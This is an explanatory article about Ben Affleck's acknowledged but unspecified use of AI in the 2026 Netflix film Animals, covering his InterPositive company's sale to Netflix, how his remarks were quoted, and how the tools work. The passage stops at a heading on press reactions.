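# Ben Affleck's undisclosed use of AI in the Netflix film Animals

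## What is Animals, and how is Affleck tied to Netflix's AI tools?

*Animals* is a 2026 American crime thriller about a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and his wife, who must raise a ransom for their kidnapped son. Ben Affleck directed, co-wrote and co-produced the film and plays the lead. Netflix released it on 9 October 2026. Nine days earlier, Affleck told the audience at Screentime, Bloomberg's annual entertainment business conference in Los Angeles, that he had used artificial intelligence "for lots of things" in the film and was hesitant to point out what they were, according to The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026). By then, Netflix had bought a company he founded that makes AI tools for film-makers, paying more than half a billion dollars for it in March, and he had become an adviser to Netflix.

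### The film and its production

Affleck plays Mark Kimball, an independent candidate who is behind in the race and has put his savings into the campaign. On Halloween an anonymous caller threatens to kill his young son unless Mark and his wife Abigail (Kerry Washington) pay $7 million by midnight, which they cannot do. Mark's campaign manager, Sam Allison (Steven Yeun), suggests a ransom specialist, Dayle Burton (Gillian Anderson). Then the Kimballs' son turns up unharmed. The kidnappers have mistakenly taken the son of the family's housekeeper, Cecilia (Adriana Paz). Luis Gerardo Méndez plays Cecilia's partner, Ramon.

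Affleck shares the writing credit with Connor O. McIntyre and Billy Ray, and the three present the script as an original. However, the mix-up in its plot has been used before. Tallerico (2026), in *Animals review*, called the setup nearly identical to that of Akira Kurosawa's 1963 Japanese film *High and Low*, which LaineyGossip's *Netflix loves Ben Affleck* traced to Ed McBain's novel *King's Ransom*.

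The resemblance nearly ended the project. In January 2024 Netflix announced *Animals* with Matt Damon, Affleck's friend and frequent collaborator, in the lead and Affleck only directing and producing. Jennifer Garner, Affleck's former wife, was in talks to play Abigail. *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’* (Chitwood, 2026) reported from an interview with Affleck that he then learned, in a phone call he described as devastating, that Spike Lee and Denzel Washington already had a film with a similar plot in production. That film was *Highest 2 Lowest*, Lee's version of the Kurosawa story. *Ben Affleck’s Upcoming Netflix Crime Thriller ‘Animals’* (Hurst, 2026) attributed the delay to a clash with Affleck's work on *The Accountant 2*, though both reasons may have contributed.

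By the time work on the film resumed in February 2025, Damon had committed to Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* and had to leave the cast, but he stayed on as a producer. Affleck took over the part of Mark, which made Garner an awkward choice to play his wife, and Washington replaced her. Shooting began in Los Angeles on 7 March 2025 and, according to Hurst, finished in mid-April. Robert Elswit shot the film, and William Goldenberg and Christopher Rouse edited it. It is Affleck's sixth feature as a director and runs about an hour and 45 minutes.

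*Animals* opened in select cinemas on the same day it began streaming on Netflix, a plan The Week's *‘Animals’* (2026) had reported in August. LaineyGossip pointed out that the film did not get one of Netflix's exclusive theatrical windows, the weeks in which a film plays only in cinemas.

### Effects that nobody sees, and two ways of disclosing them

Post-production is the work on a film after shooting: editing, colour, sound and visual effects. Visual effects are images that someone creates or alters after the shoot, whether or not the viewer is meant to notice. They include dragons and collapsing bridges, but also small repairs. Suppose an actor walks past a shop window at night and the glass reflects a lamp on a stand and half of a camera operator. An effects artist paints both out and fills in the dark street. Films normally run at 24 frames a second, so a four-second shot means 96 frames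 to repair. If the artist does it well, viewers won't know the shot was altered.

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from examples and uses them to produce new images, video, sound or text. In the shop window, it could fill the hole with a plausible piece of street, saving the artist most of the painting. Similar software can also generate a whole clip from a typed sentence, without a camera or actors. A director who has done either can truthfully say "we used AI", so it isn't clear from that phrase alone which kind of use the director means.

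The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* distinguished three kinds of AI in film. The first is models such as Sora and Kling, which make entirely new images or video. The second is software that already helps crews clean up effects, adjust lighting or speed up editing. The third is synthetic performances, which rely on a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. The Ankler argued that most of Hollywood's anger is directed at the models that make video from nothing. These categories are useful, but they overlap, because a post-production tool can also be generative AI. According to TheWrap, Affleck's company offered to add missing shots to a film, and a shot that nobody filmed is a new image, however modest its purpose.

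Film-makers who use any of this can tell the public in two ways. General disclosure means saying only that they used AI in a film. Specific disclosure means saying which shots, sounds or tasks they used it for. In the shop window example, "we used AI on this film" is general, while "we used AI to take the crew out of reflections" is specific because it names a task, even though it doesn't name a shot.

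At Screentime, Affleck made a general disclosure and explained why he was reluctant to go further. Netflix Tudum's promotional page for the film, *In Animals, Ben Affleck and Kerry Washington Face a Mysterious Threat* (2026), which carries the film's release date, does not mention AI. It covers the plot, the cast, the Los Angeles shoot and the producers' stated commitment to keeping film jobs in the city.

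With only a general disclosure, viewers may suspect any shot of using AI without being able to confirm it. Tallerico thought the film looked drab for one that Elswit had photographed and, citing Affleck's remark, wondered whether some of its views of the city were made with AI.

### InterPositive and the sale to Netflix

Affleck quietly founded InterPositive in 2022 after noticing how often AI fell short in film production, Davies reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Netflix buys Ben Affleck's AI film tech company, InterPositive*. He and a group of engineers built a set of training data, the material an AI model learns from, on a controlled soundstage. The resulting tools are for post-production and work from footage a production has already shot.

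Hardly anyone outside InterPositive knew about the company before Netflix bought it. A person who regularly works with AI start-ups told TheWrap that they had never heard of it before the sale, and that none of the many others they asked in the field had either. Two more people knew that Affleck was working on something but not what it was. The company's LinkedIn page went up the day Netflix announced the purchase.

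That day was 5 March 2026. Under the terms in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, the entire InterPositive team moved to Netflix and Affleck joined as senior adviser. Willkie (2026), the law firm that acted for the sellers, described him as InterPositive's founder and chief executive. In *Netflix Could Pay as Much as $600 Million*, a report for *Variety*, Spangler and Durham counted 16 people on the team and wrote that Netflix meant to offer the tools to its creative partners and had no plans to sell them commercially. A director who wants to use them now has to be working with Netflix, as Affleck is.

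Two prices have been reported for Netflix's purchase of InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI startup. On 11 March, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) gave the higher one, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal. They said that Netflix had paid less than that in cash, and that InterPositive's owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets. Netflix declined to comment. The lower price comes from a regulatory filing in which Netflix recorded an acquisition completed in March 2026 for approximately $587 million in cash. The sentence in the filing does not name the company, but Manfredi (2026) identified it as InterPositive in July, in *Netflix Paid $587 Million in Cash for Ben Affleck's AI Startup InterPositive*.

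These figures are compatible because Bloomberg's $600 million was a ceiling that included money the sellers had yet to earn, while $587 million is the purchase price Netflix recorded in its accounts. If the ceiling was exact and Netflix paid all $587 million at the start, only about $13 million depended on the targets. Bloomberg's sources may well have been rounding, so that remainder could be somewhat larger or smaller. The filing is the more reliable source, so $587 million is the better figure. That is nearly $37 million for each member of the team.

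This total is only an upper limit on what Affleck received, because the other investors' shares are not known. Spangler and Durham noted that neither he nor Netflix had revealed who those investors were.

Affleck has a separate tie to Netflix through Artists Equity, the studio that produced *Animals*. He founded it with Damon and Gerry Cardinale of the investment firm RedBird Capital. According to TheWrap, Netflix signed a first-look deal with the studio about a week before the InterPositive announcement. Under the deal, Artists Equity offers its projects to Netflix before anyone else. The Week called it a multiyear deal and linked it to the success of *The Rip*, an Artists Equity thriller with Affleck and Damon that Netflix released in January 2026. *Animals* was already a Netflix film before the deal and did not depend on it.

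### What Affleck stood to gain at each stage

The film and the company overlapped for the whole of the production, and Affleck's interest changed while he was still making the film.

| Period | *Animals* | Affleck's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Not yet announced | Founds InterPositive without publicity |
| January 2024 to February 2025 | Netflix announces the film; Affleck delays and recasts it | Director and producer of a Netflix film, and founder of an AI company that few people know about |
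| March to April 2025 | Shooting in Los Angeles | Now also the star; InterPositive still secret |
| April 2025 to early March 2026 | Time available for post-production before the sale | InterPositive still independent and unsold |
| Late February to 5 March 2026 | No release yet | Artists Equity signs its first-look deal; Netflix announces the purchase of InterPositive |
| March to October 2026 | Remaining post-production, trailer, release | Senior adviser to Netflix, perhaps with performance payments still to come |

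The end of post-production is the hardest of these dates to establish. Hurst gave a confirmed running time in the summer of 2026, which suggests that the edit was finished or nearly finished by then. Visual effects and colour work often continue after the edit is settled, so some work may have continued later. Post-production lasted at most about ten and a half months before the sale and seven months after it. Affleck had all his footage by mid-April 2025, so much of the editing probably happened before the sale.

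Any AI work done in those earlier months would have come before Affleck sold InterPositive. A finished feature by a well-known director is about the best demonstration such a company could have, and Netflix, the eventual buyer, was already going to distribute this one. Affleck therefore had a reason to try his own tools on the film, but that is not evidence that he did. TheWrap noted that InterPositive's creative technology manager had joined in July from Eyeline, Netflix's in-house effects and research arm, though one hire is weak evidence of talks about a sale. Because the company was secret, a journalist who visited the cutting room in 2025 would have had no reason to ask about it.

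After 5 March 2026 the money from the sale was largely settled, and Affleck's interest lay more in how the purchase turned out. If the performance targets that Bloomberg reported were real, he and the other former owners could still earn something from InterPositive's success. He also had a public role at Netflix, which needed to persuade wary film-makers to use InterPositive's tools. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, told TheWrap in March that InterPositive did not yet have a "fully complete and ready to go tool for every production". Any use of the tools on *Animals* before then would have involved an even earlier version.

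All of this concerns motive and doesn't establish which software Affleck used. The A.V. Club took it as obvious that the AI in *Animals* was InterPositive's. That is a reasonable guess, since he had spent four years on such tools, but in the Screentime remarks that The A.V. Club quoted, he talks about AI in general and names no product. Even if every AI-assisted shot in the film came from another company's software, Affleck would still have an interest, because he was describing a practice that he had just sold to Netflix and was now advising it on.

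## What did Affleck say, and what did he leave out?

Affleck talked about AI in at least four interviews around the release of *Animals*: on stage at Screentime, with The Hollywood Reporter, with TheWrap and on a GQ podcast. Most of the early news coverage relies on a few sentences from Screentime, which outlets shortened, paraphrased and combined with things he had said elsewhere, changing some of the best-known wording.

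### Screentime, 30 September

Lucas Shaw of Bloomberg interviewed Affleck about AI and several other subjects on the evening of Wednesday 30 September. That night, *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026) led with an older dispute. In January, Damon had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Netflix urged the pair to restate a film's plot several times for distracted viewers. Affleck called such a note idiotic and said Netflix had given him no notes on *Animals*. If so, he probably decided to use AI himself, though a studio's notes usually concern the story and the edit more than the software.

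The AI remarks spread the next day through The Hollywood Reporter, a trade publication. The A.V. Club and GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* both credited its report for their quotations. On 2 October, *Fortune*'s *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (Fore, 2026) linked to Bloomberg's own recording. According to Fore, Affleck was answering a question about AI's role in the film, so he confirmed its use but did not raise the subject himself.

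GamesRadar+ quoted Affleck as saying, "I used [AI] for lots of things in that movie." A reporter supplied the bracketed word, presumably where Affleck had said "it". This doesn't mislead, because a few sentences later he said, "But yes, we did use it."

Affleck added that he was "a little bit hesitant to point out what they are", or even to talk about it. He had already disclosed in general terms that he used AI, but he held back the specifics. The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck says he used AI 'for lots of things' in 'Animals'* (2026) described him as hesitant to reveal exactly *where* he had used it. That is a little too narrow, because "what they are" refers to the things he used AI for, which includes the kinds of task as well as the shots. Other paraphrases were firmer. *Ben Affleck reveals he used AI in new movie Animals*, on the site Film-News, said he "did not want to reveal" where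 the AI was. Affleck had only called himself hesitant, but the firmer wording describes the result fairly well, since he doesn't name a single use in the rest of the quoted answer.

His reason was that people in his business are "trying to foster the illusion of reality". He asked the audience to imagine a magician who, before the first trick, points out a second hidden rabbit and a "plant", an accomplice sitting among the spectators. The A.V. Club quotes him as saying the show is then "sort of ruined, right?", while Fore quotes "it sort of ruins it". Such small differences are common when two people transcribe the same speech, and the meaning here is the same, but they suggest some caution about basing an argument on any single word.

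Affleck then said he thought the film was a good example "because it's a very human movie", which could mean that it is a story about people or that people made it. GamesRadar+ reported him as insisting that *Animals* was still "very human" despite the AI. But he gave the film's humanity as his reason for calling it a good example, and wasn't conceding that AI had threatened it.

The reports also differ on what Affleck meant by "another form of computing". *Ben Affleck defends using AI in new movie Animals*, also on Film-News, presents the phrase as a defence of his decision to use AI in the film. In the longer quotation in Fore's article, he says that when frightened people try the technology, they stop seeing a "nebulous, abstract, terrifying alien" and find something that resembles other computing. According to The A.V. Club, he then described AI as part of a long series of technical improvements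 in film and television. Neither remark describes anything he did on *Animals*.

In the same passage, Affleck dismissed predictions that AI will kill everyone or wipe out half of white-collar jobs as "propaganda". In *Ben Affleck rejects 'propaganda' opposing AI, insists emerging technology will help filmmakers*, Wulfsohn (2026) broadened this to propaganda against AI in general. Fore reported that Affleck's own worries were about his children's schooling, a 30% rise over three years in the number of A grades at colleges, and "learned helplessness".

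### Where "ethical" came from

The claim that Affleck called his use of AI ethical goes back to the "good example" sentence. Its wording shifted within two days.

| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The A.V. Club, quotation | "a good example (of how to use AI ethically)" |
| 1 October | The A.V. Club, headline | Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use |
| 1 October | GamesRadar+ | He felt it was a "good example" of using AI ethically |
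| 2 October | The Express Tribune | He used AI "in what he considers an ethical way" |

A reporter probably added the phrase "of how to use AI ethically" to the quotation. It appears in round brackets, which could in principle mark an aside that Affleck spoke himself, since reporters normally put their own additions in square ones. But in the magician passage, GamesRadar+ printed the word "And" with a round bracket before it and a square one after it, as if someone had started converting one style to the other and stopped halfway. The A.V. Club has the same word in square brackets, and Fore's version omits it. "And" was therefore almost certainly an addition, and The Hollywood Reporter probably marked its additions with round brackets.

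The reporter didn't necessarily make it up. "I thought it was a good example" is unclear unless readers know what it is an example of, and reporters often fill such gaps from the question or an earlier answer. Shaw may have asked about ethical uses of AI, or Affleck may have brought them up earlier. The two men were likely discussing ethics, but the published quotations don't establish that Affleck used the word "ethical."

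GamesRadar+ handled this best, putting quotation marks around "good example" but not around "ethically". It also said, without quoting him, that he meant this in contrast to typing in a prompt and seeing what comes out. The A.V. Club's headline is harder to interpret. The article is sarcastic throughout, so the writer may have put quotation marks around "ethical" to express doubt rather than to quote Affleck, but someone who sees only the headline can't tell. The Express Tribune's later story dropped the brackets and presented the phrase as Affleck's stated opinion.

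On stage, Affleck gave the human quality of the film as his reason. He did not say in that sentence what the software had been trained on, whether performers had agreed to anything, or who had done the work.

### What was "really simple"?

He did give such rules in a separate interview with The Hollywood Reporter, which AsiaOne's *Ben Affleck explains his 'really simple' approach to using AI* (2026) quoted at length on 3 October. He said he wouldn't use AI trained on copyrighted work or his peers' work, and that he had no interest in films where "you just type things and things come out". He wanted the technology in the hands of companies that have signed agreements with Hollywood's unions, because he didn't trust many tech platforms to ask performers' permission or pay them.

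AsiaOne's headline and opening sentence put "really simple" in quotation marks, but none of the quotations that follow contains the phrase. *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI*, on Film-News, is nearly the same text but shortens the phrase to "simple". Affleck may well have said "really simple", since a headline writer would have little reason to invent so plain a phrase. Whether or not he did, it describes his rules for choosing AI tools. The headline appeared in a week of stories about *Animals*, so anyone who read only the headline could easily have concluded that the AI in the film was simple, which nothing in the quotations supports.

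Affleck also phrased his rules in the conditional. "I wouldn't use" states a policy, and AsiaOne presented it as how he means to use AI from now on. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say that he followed the same policy on *Animals*, though readers might naturally assume he did.

Affleck came closest to talking about finished work when he argued that film-makers get much better results from such tools than tech companies do. "And we have, and we did," he added, without naming a film. He described the tools on offer at Netflix as a "discrete set" that directors may take or leave, and as "another interesting post tool", meaning one for post-production. He said they were "not about making fake people or replacing anybody, ever". This was a strong claim about the tools' purpose, but he did not quite tell viewers that *Animals* contains no digital replicas.

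Affleck also said in the interview that if viewers can see the AI or tell what it is, "you've ruined it", and he compared this to a bad visual effect or a bad performance. This argument for invisibility is about poor workmanship, unlike the comparison to a magician, who spoils the show by talking. A director could agree with it and still publish a full list of AI shots.

### Two interviews on release day

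Both of the later interviews appeared on 9 October, when the film came out. Chitwood had spoken to Affleck for TheWrap some days earlier, and the article's subheading lists "what he used AI for in his kidnapping thriller" among the things he discussed. This suggests a fuller answer than the one at Screentime, and a specific disclosure if he named even one task. But the subheading doesn't show how much detail he gave, which could be anything from a list of repairs to a phrase such as "some clean-up". The safest reading is that Affleck returned to the subject after Screentime and may have become less reluctant to discuss it within days.

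When Zach Baron asked Ben Affleck about the sale of InterPositive on GQ's podcast *One More Question*, Affleck gave a long, indirect answer, according to Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026). Affleck said he had liked computers since he was young and had followed film's move from analogue to digital, including in visual effects. He taught himself some Python, though he disparaged his own code. His fame got him into companies such as Google and OpenAI, where he questioned the engineers. Software that could make realistic video from a few keystrokes frightened him at first, but he then decided that the people building it didn't know how film-makers work or how images are made in the real world.

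So he raised money, hired engineers and spent about eight months shooting footage with many cameras. He used the footage for the last stage of training on openly available models, to make them perform particular film-making tasks. This is much more precise than anything he said at Screentime, but it concerns how he built the tools, and Europa Press reported nothing from him about their use in *Animals*. He also said in passing that he hadn't been the only owner and that the reported price was wrong, but he didn't give the right one. It isn't clear which price he meant, so the remark is no reason to set aside the figure in Netflix's regulatory filing.

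Affleck became more open about his principles and his engineering over the course of these interviews. Whether he also became more open about the film depends on what he told TheWrap.

### What the remarks leave open

"Lots of things" doesn't tell us how much of the film involved AI. *Animals* runs for about 105 minutes. Ten small repairs, each on a four-second shot, would count as ten things but affect well under 1% of it. Adjusting the lighting in every night scene would count as one thing but could affect a large part of the film. Affleck's phrase fits the first case better, but it doesn't exclude much more extensive use. Other directors have been more specific, apparently in no more than a sentence each. GamesRadar+ pointed readers to stories in which Danny Boyle said his forthcoming Netflix film contains "about 30 seconds" of AI, and Andy Serkis said AI did some of the de-aging in *The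 Hunt for Gollum*.

At Screentime, Affleck didn't identify any shots that used AI. He didn't say whether he had used it on pictures, sound or both, or whether he had used it only in post-production. Several reports described InterPositive instead. The A.V. Club quoted his March statement about missing shots, replaced backgrounds and incorrect lighting, and The Express Tribune gave a similar list directly after his remarks about *Animals*. These lists describe what the company designed its tools to do, but a reader could easily mistake them for a list of what AI did in the film.

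He didn't name the software either. InterPositive remains the obvious candidate because he mentioned a proprietary dataset in The Hollywood Reporter interview, but in the quoted passage he was explaining why he built the dataset, not which program he used while finishing *Animals*. He also didn't say when the AI work took place, which would show whether he was then an independent founder testing his own product or an adviser to Netflix.

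Affleck also didn't say who did the work. He moved from "I used" to "we did use it" without explaining who "we" were. They could have been the film's editors, an outside effects company, InterPositive's engineers or some mixture. He told the Screentime audience that films using AI now have the same number of people, and "in fact, more people technically are being employed", but in the remarks Fore quotes, he doesn't say that *Animals* was one of those films. Fore compared the claim with Labor Department figures showing that the American film and video production industry lost 49,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026, a fall of 21%. Generative AI wasn't useful to film crews for much of that decade, so the figures can't show that it caused the losses, and they can't test Affleck's claim about particular films. Comparing the crew list for *Animals* with one for a similar thriller made without AI would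 provide better evidence.

Netflix's own page for the film didn't mention AI, even after Netflix Tudum updated it on 9 October, nine days after Screentime, to say that *Animals* was now streaming. The page promotes the "glistening hills of Los Angeles" as the film's backdrop and calls the city an integral part of the story, but it doesn't say whether some of those views are AI-made, as Tallerico wondered. End credits usually name the effects companies, but a company's name alone wouldn't show whether its artists had used AI. The A.V. Club, GamesRadar+ and The Express Tribune published their reports on 1 and 2 October, before the film came out. They cited neither credits nor press notes and relied on Affleck's word that *Animals* used AI at all.

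## What could AI have done in this film?

Affleck has said a little more about the AI work in *Animals* than "lots of things". Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, a Russian news item that links to Deadline's report on Screentime, reports him saying that AI let the film-makers work faster, mostly in post-production, and do things that would otherwise have been out of reach. The article paraphrases his English remarks in Russian, so it isn't evidence of his exact wording.

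"Mostly" leaves room for some use before or during the shoot, such as planning shots. When Affleck referred to things out of reach, he probably meant work that this production couldn't have afforded, since effects artists can produce almost any image with enough time and money. If so, AI added something that the film would otherwise lack, as well as speeding up repairs that the crew would have made anyway. Any task he named to Chitwood belongs with these confirmed uses.

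None of this is unusual for Netflix. The company reported that productions had used generative AI on around 300 of its titles in 2026 by mid-July, according to *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026). Most of that work was also in post-production, where Netflix wanted complex shots faster and at a lower cost. Affleck's description would fit most of those titles, so it doesn't identify any particular software.

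### How InterPositive's system works

The AI tools Affleck knows best are InterPositive's. Public information about them comes from Netflix's announcement, a filmed conversation between Affleck and two Netflix executives, and a set of patents. The announcement and the conversation are promotional, and a patent can claim an invention that never becomes a working product. But the sources describe the same basic process, in which InterPositive trains a base model on footage it shot for the purpose, a production adapts that model to its own film, and someone then asks for a change to a shot.

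According to Netflix, InterPositive tried to use the vocabulary of directors and cinematographers when it built the base model. *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company* (Follows, 2026) examines one of the patents, a 68-page document that names Affleck as the inventor. The patent covers a "captioner", a model that takes a clip and uses this vocabulary to describe how it was filmed. Where most such models would describe a woman sitting at a table, this one is meant to identify the focal length of the lens, the movement and angle of the camera, how much of the picture is in focus, and whether one object partly hides another. To train it, InterPositive starts with clips that already have descriptions, extracts individual frames and labels each frame with these features.

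A captioner is probably only indirectly useful to an editor, because it doesn't change any images. Software that generates video learns from clips paired with descriptions, and it follows instructions best when they resemble those descriptions. If the descriptions mention a 50 mm lens and a slow move towards a woman's face, and not just the woman and a table, a director can ask for the lens and the camera move too.

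The system also needs to know how far away things are. Lidar is a technique that measures distance with laser light. Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data*, a page that reproduces US patent office records, quotes an Affleck patent on matching flat video with three-dimensional Lidar measurements. Distance matters because near objects move across the picture more than far ones when the camera moves, an effect called parallax. For a camera that slides sideways, the shift on the sensor is roughly

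$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{camera movement}}{\text{distance to the object}}$$

If a camera with a 50 mm lens slides 10 cm sideways, an actor two metres away shifts by 2.5 mm on the sensor, while a wall 20 metres away shifts by 0.25 mm. On a sensor 25 mm wide, the actor moves a tenth of the frame's width and the wall a hundredth. Software that gets the distances wrong will make the wall slide along with the actor, and the shot will look like a cardboard cut-out in front of a photograph.

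According to the same records, Affleck's side filed another patent application in November 2024. Its claims combine Lidar with synthetic data (computer-made training examples), annotated footage from real shoots and feedback from productions. The examiner issued a final rejection, mainly because earlier work made the method obvious, which doesn't show whether the method works. The applicant can still ask for reconsideration after a final rejection.

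InterPositive probably started with the open models that Affleck mentioned on the GQ podcast and trained them further on its soundstage footage. Those models would already have been able to generate video, and the extra training would have made them behave more like a camera crew. The soundstage footage alone probably wasn't enough to train a model from scratch. TheWrap noted that training a proper model takes an enormous amount of data, although InterPositive's would be much narrower than Google's or OpenAI's.

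The production then adapts the base model with its dailies, the unedited footage from each day of shooting. TheWrap called the result a "mini-model" for that one film. Moltenbrey's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing?* reports that Affleck told the Netflix executives the process was not about "generating something from nothing".

This complicates one of InterPositive's selling points, that its models focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances", as Affleck put it in a statement published by Netflix. In the filmed conversation, however, he said the tool works because it is "trained on the character that the actor has already built". Both can be true if the first remark is about the base model and the second about the mini-model. But dailies show actors, so a model adapted to a film has learned from their faces and movements as well as from the film's lenses and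 lighting.

Less is publicly known about the last step, the request, than about the others. Elizabeth Stone of Netflix told TheWrap that the tools don't use text-to-video prompts and that they fit into existing production work. The user presumably selects a shot and uses camera terms to specify a change. Netflix also said the tools have built-in restraints to protect "creative intent", but didn't explain what these prevent.

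### Four changes to a shot

AI could have relit finished shots, changing where the light comes from while keeping the same performance. The software has to estimate the shape of everything in the frame, because the light a surface receives depends on its angle to the lamp. For a matt surface, brightness falls with the cosine of that angle, so a cheek turned 60 degrees away gets half the light of one that faces the lamp. A person still has to decide where to place the virtual lamp and whether it improves the scene. USC Viterbi's *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking* (2025) describes an AI-assisted relighting workflow, unconnected with InterPositive, that lets film-makers add a harsh side-light or a dim blue mood after the shoot while keeping the original resolution.

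This would have been useful for *Animals*. The ransom in the story is due at midnight on Halloween, but the shoot took five or six weeks, so the crew may have filmed scenes set minutes apart on different days and under different skies.

To replace a background, the software first separates the actors from what is behind them. Effects artists do this by rotoscoping, or tracing a figure through the footage, and AI makes the tracing far more efficient, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. The director then chooses the new background, which can be footage of a real street or a street the software has invented. Both count as background replacement. Someone also has to check the edges, because these shots tend to fail around loose hair and motion blur.

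Reframing changes what the camera seems to have been pointing at. If a director crops a shot to the middle half of its width and height, only a quarter of the original pixels remain. To enlarge the crop to the original size, software has to supply three of every four pixels by estimating the detail between those the camera recorded. Widening the frame is harder because the camera recorded nothing beyond the edge, so the software has to invent what appears there. Moving the apparent camera position is harder still, since the far side of a lamp or a face comes into view. *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (Palmeri, 2026) lists reframing among InterPositive's functions, along with colour adjustment and visual effects, but the term could cover anything from a tighter crop to a largely new image.

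Filling in a missing shot is the most demanding task for the software. It takes the rest of the scene and a description of the shot the director wants, and generates footage that no camera recorded. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI* gave the example of a shot the crew forgot to get before sunset. The new shot has to match the scene around it. For example, if Ana looks to the right at Tom, Tom should normally look to the left at Ana. Netflix said the model learned "editorial consistency", which probably refers to rules like this. The director has to decide whether the scene needs the shot, which version to keep, and whether to let software invent what an actor does.

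InterPositive has also advertised smaller jobs, such as removing the wires that hold up a stunt performer. No Film School gives the example of fixing a coffee cup that moves between takes. Effects crews did both long before generative AI, so the software would change how long the work takes more than what appears on screen.

### A hypothetical example: the missing close-up

This is a made-up example, not a scene from *Animals*. Ana and Tom argue at a kitchen table. The crew films a wide shot of both of them and a close-up of Ana talking. Weeks later, during editing, the director realises that the scene depends on Tom's silence, but nobody filmed a close-up of him. The editor needs three seconds (72 frames) of Tom listening.

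The director could reshoot the scene, but would have to bring back the actor, a crew and the kitchen. That may be hard if the actor has cut his hair for another part or the builders have taken down the set. The advantage is that the actor performs the silence himself, and the director can ask him to do it again with less anger.

A conventional effects team could enlarge Tom's face from the wide shot, where it takes up 480 pixels. A close-up needs about 1,920, so the face would have to be four times larger in each direction. Software would have to fill in 15 of every 16 pixels, and the result would probably look soft. The team could instead find a close-up of Tom listening in another scene, cut him out and place him in the kitchen. The result would be sharp and the performance would be the actor's own, though he was reacting to something else. This only works if such a close-up exists and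 its angle and light match well enough.

A tool like InterPositive's, if it works as advertised, would have learned Tom's face from the dailies of other scenes and the kitchen from this one. The director specifies the lens, angle, light and what Tom does. The software returns several versions, the editor picks the best, and an artist repairs any faults, such as a shirt collar that changes shape halfway through. Nobody has to find a matching close-up or rebuild the kitchen. But because the actor never gave this reaction, the shot contains a digital replica, even though it lasts three seconds and was only meant to fix a gap in the edit.

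The director could avoid copying anyone by asking instead for three seconds of Tom's phone lighting up on the table, unanswered, which might serve the same purpose in the story. Either shot would take 72 frames from the same tool, and the director could truthfully say "we used AI" about both. Viewers and the actor's colleagues would need a more specific disclosure to know which shot it was.

### Which uses are confirmed, plausible or guesswork?

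The claims about *Animals* vary a good deal in how well anyone has supported them.

| Claim about *Animals* | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affleck used AI for a number of things | Confirmed | His own words at Screentime |
| AI sped up the work, mostly in post-production | Confirmed, but second-hand | Фильм Про, linking to Deadline |
| AI allowed things otherwise out of reach | Confirmed, but second-hand | The same paraphrase |
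| Relighting, colour changes and continuity repairs | Plausible | Advertised functions that suit a story set largely against a one-night deadline |
| Reframed shots and replaced backgrounds | Plausible | Advertised functions, useful on almost any film |
| One or more missing shots | Plausible | An advertised function, and a good match for "otherwise out of reach" |
| AI-made views of Los Angeles | Guesswork | Tallerico's impression of how the film looks |
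| AI-made crowds | Guesswork | Ideas in the patent filings |
| A copied face or voice | Guesswork | No evidence that ties it to the film |

"Plausible" here means only that such tools could do the job and that the film might have needed the work. The crew may have missed a shot, but it may also have got every shot it needed.

Affleck's AI patent filings suggest some ways the film could have used AI, but at most they show what he thought AI might do for films in general when he filed. Beverly Boy Productions' *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck’s AI Patent Filings* reports that the filings name background actors, aerial photography, insert shots (brief close views of an object or a hand) and reshoots as work that AI could reduce or replace. A film about a Los Angeles politician might well include crowds and aerial shots. However, the article is marketing for a production company, and it isn't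 careful. It counts three granted US patents and leaves out the Lidar patent that the patent office cites.

Фильм Про also lists rotoscoping, cleaning wind noise from sound recordings and tracking faces to make actors look younger as examples of what AI now does. The list describes the industry in general, not *Animals* specifically.

### Was InterPositive the tool?

The A.V. Club assumed that Affleck used InterPositive but cited no confirmation from him or Netflix. Фильм Про went further, also without evidence, and presented the film as his demonstration of what Netflix had paid for.

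There is a decent circumstantial case that Affleck used AI on *Animals*. His side filed the patent application reproduced by Prosecution Insights a little over three months before shooting began. The claims, which have since been amended, now call for real dailies and feedback from actual productions. Few founders of AI companies have a feature film of their own that could supply both, and Affleck had months of post-production before the sale to use his.

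The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* reports that Netflix "had already begun to use its technology to generate scenes" for some original productions when it bought InterPositive. "Its" could equally refer to InterPositive's tools or to Netflix's own AI effects, such as those in the Argentine production *El Eternauta*. If it refers to InterPositive's tools, they were in use on Netflix titles before March 2026, and *Animals*, the founder's own film, would be an obvious candidate. But the article doesn't name the productions.

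On the other side, the technology was still unfinished in March, according to Stone, though a tool too rough for most directors could still be usable by the man who designed it, with its engineers on hand. The 300 titles that Lang reported are a better reason for doubt. A team of 16 with an unfinished product is unlikely to account for more than a small share of them, so Netflix productions, including Affleck's, must have had plenty of other AI software available.

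InterPositive probably did some of the AI work on *Animals*. It may have done all of it, or shared it with an outside effects company whose artists used their own AI tools.

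## How did the press, critics and viewers react?

Journalists and critics did not know which shots in *Animals* Affleck had used AI on. Some objected to his using it at all, others to his withholding the details, and a few critics tried to spot it on screen. The film still spent four weeks at the top of Netflix's chart.

### Who objected, and to what?

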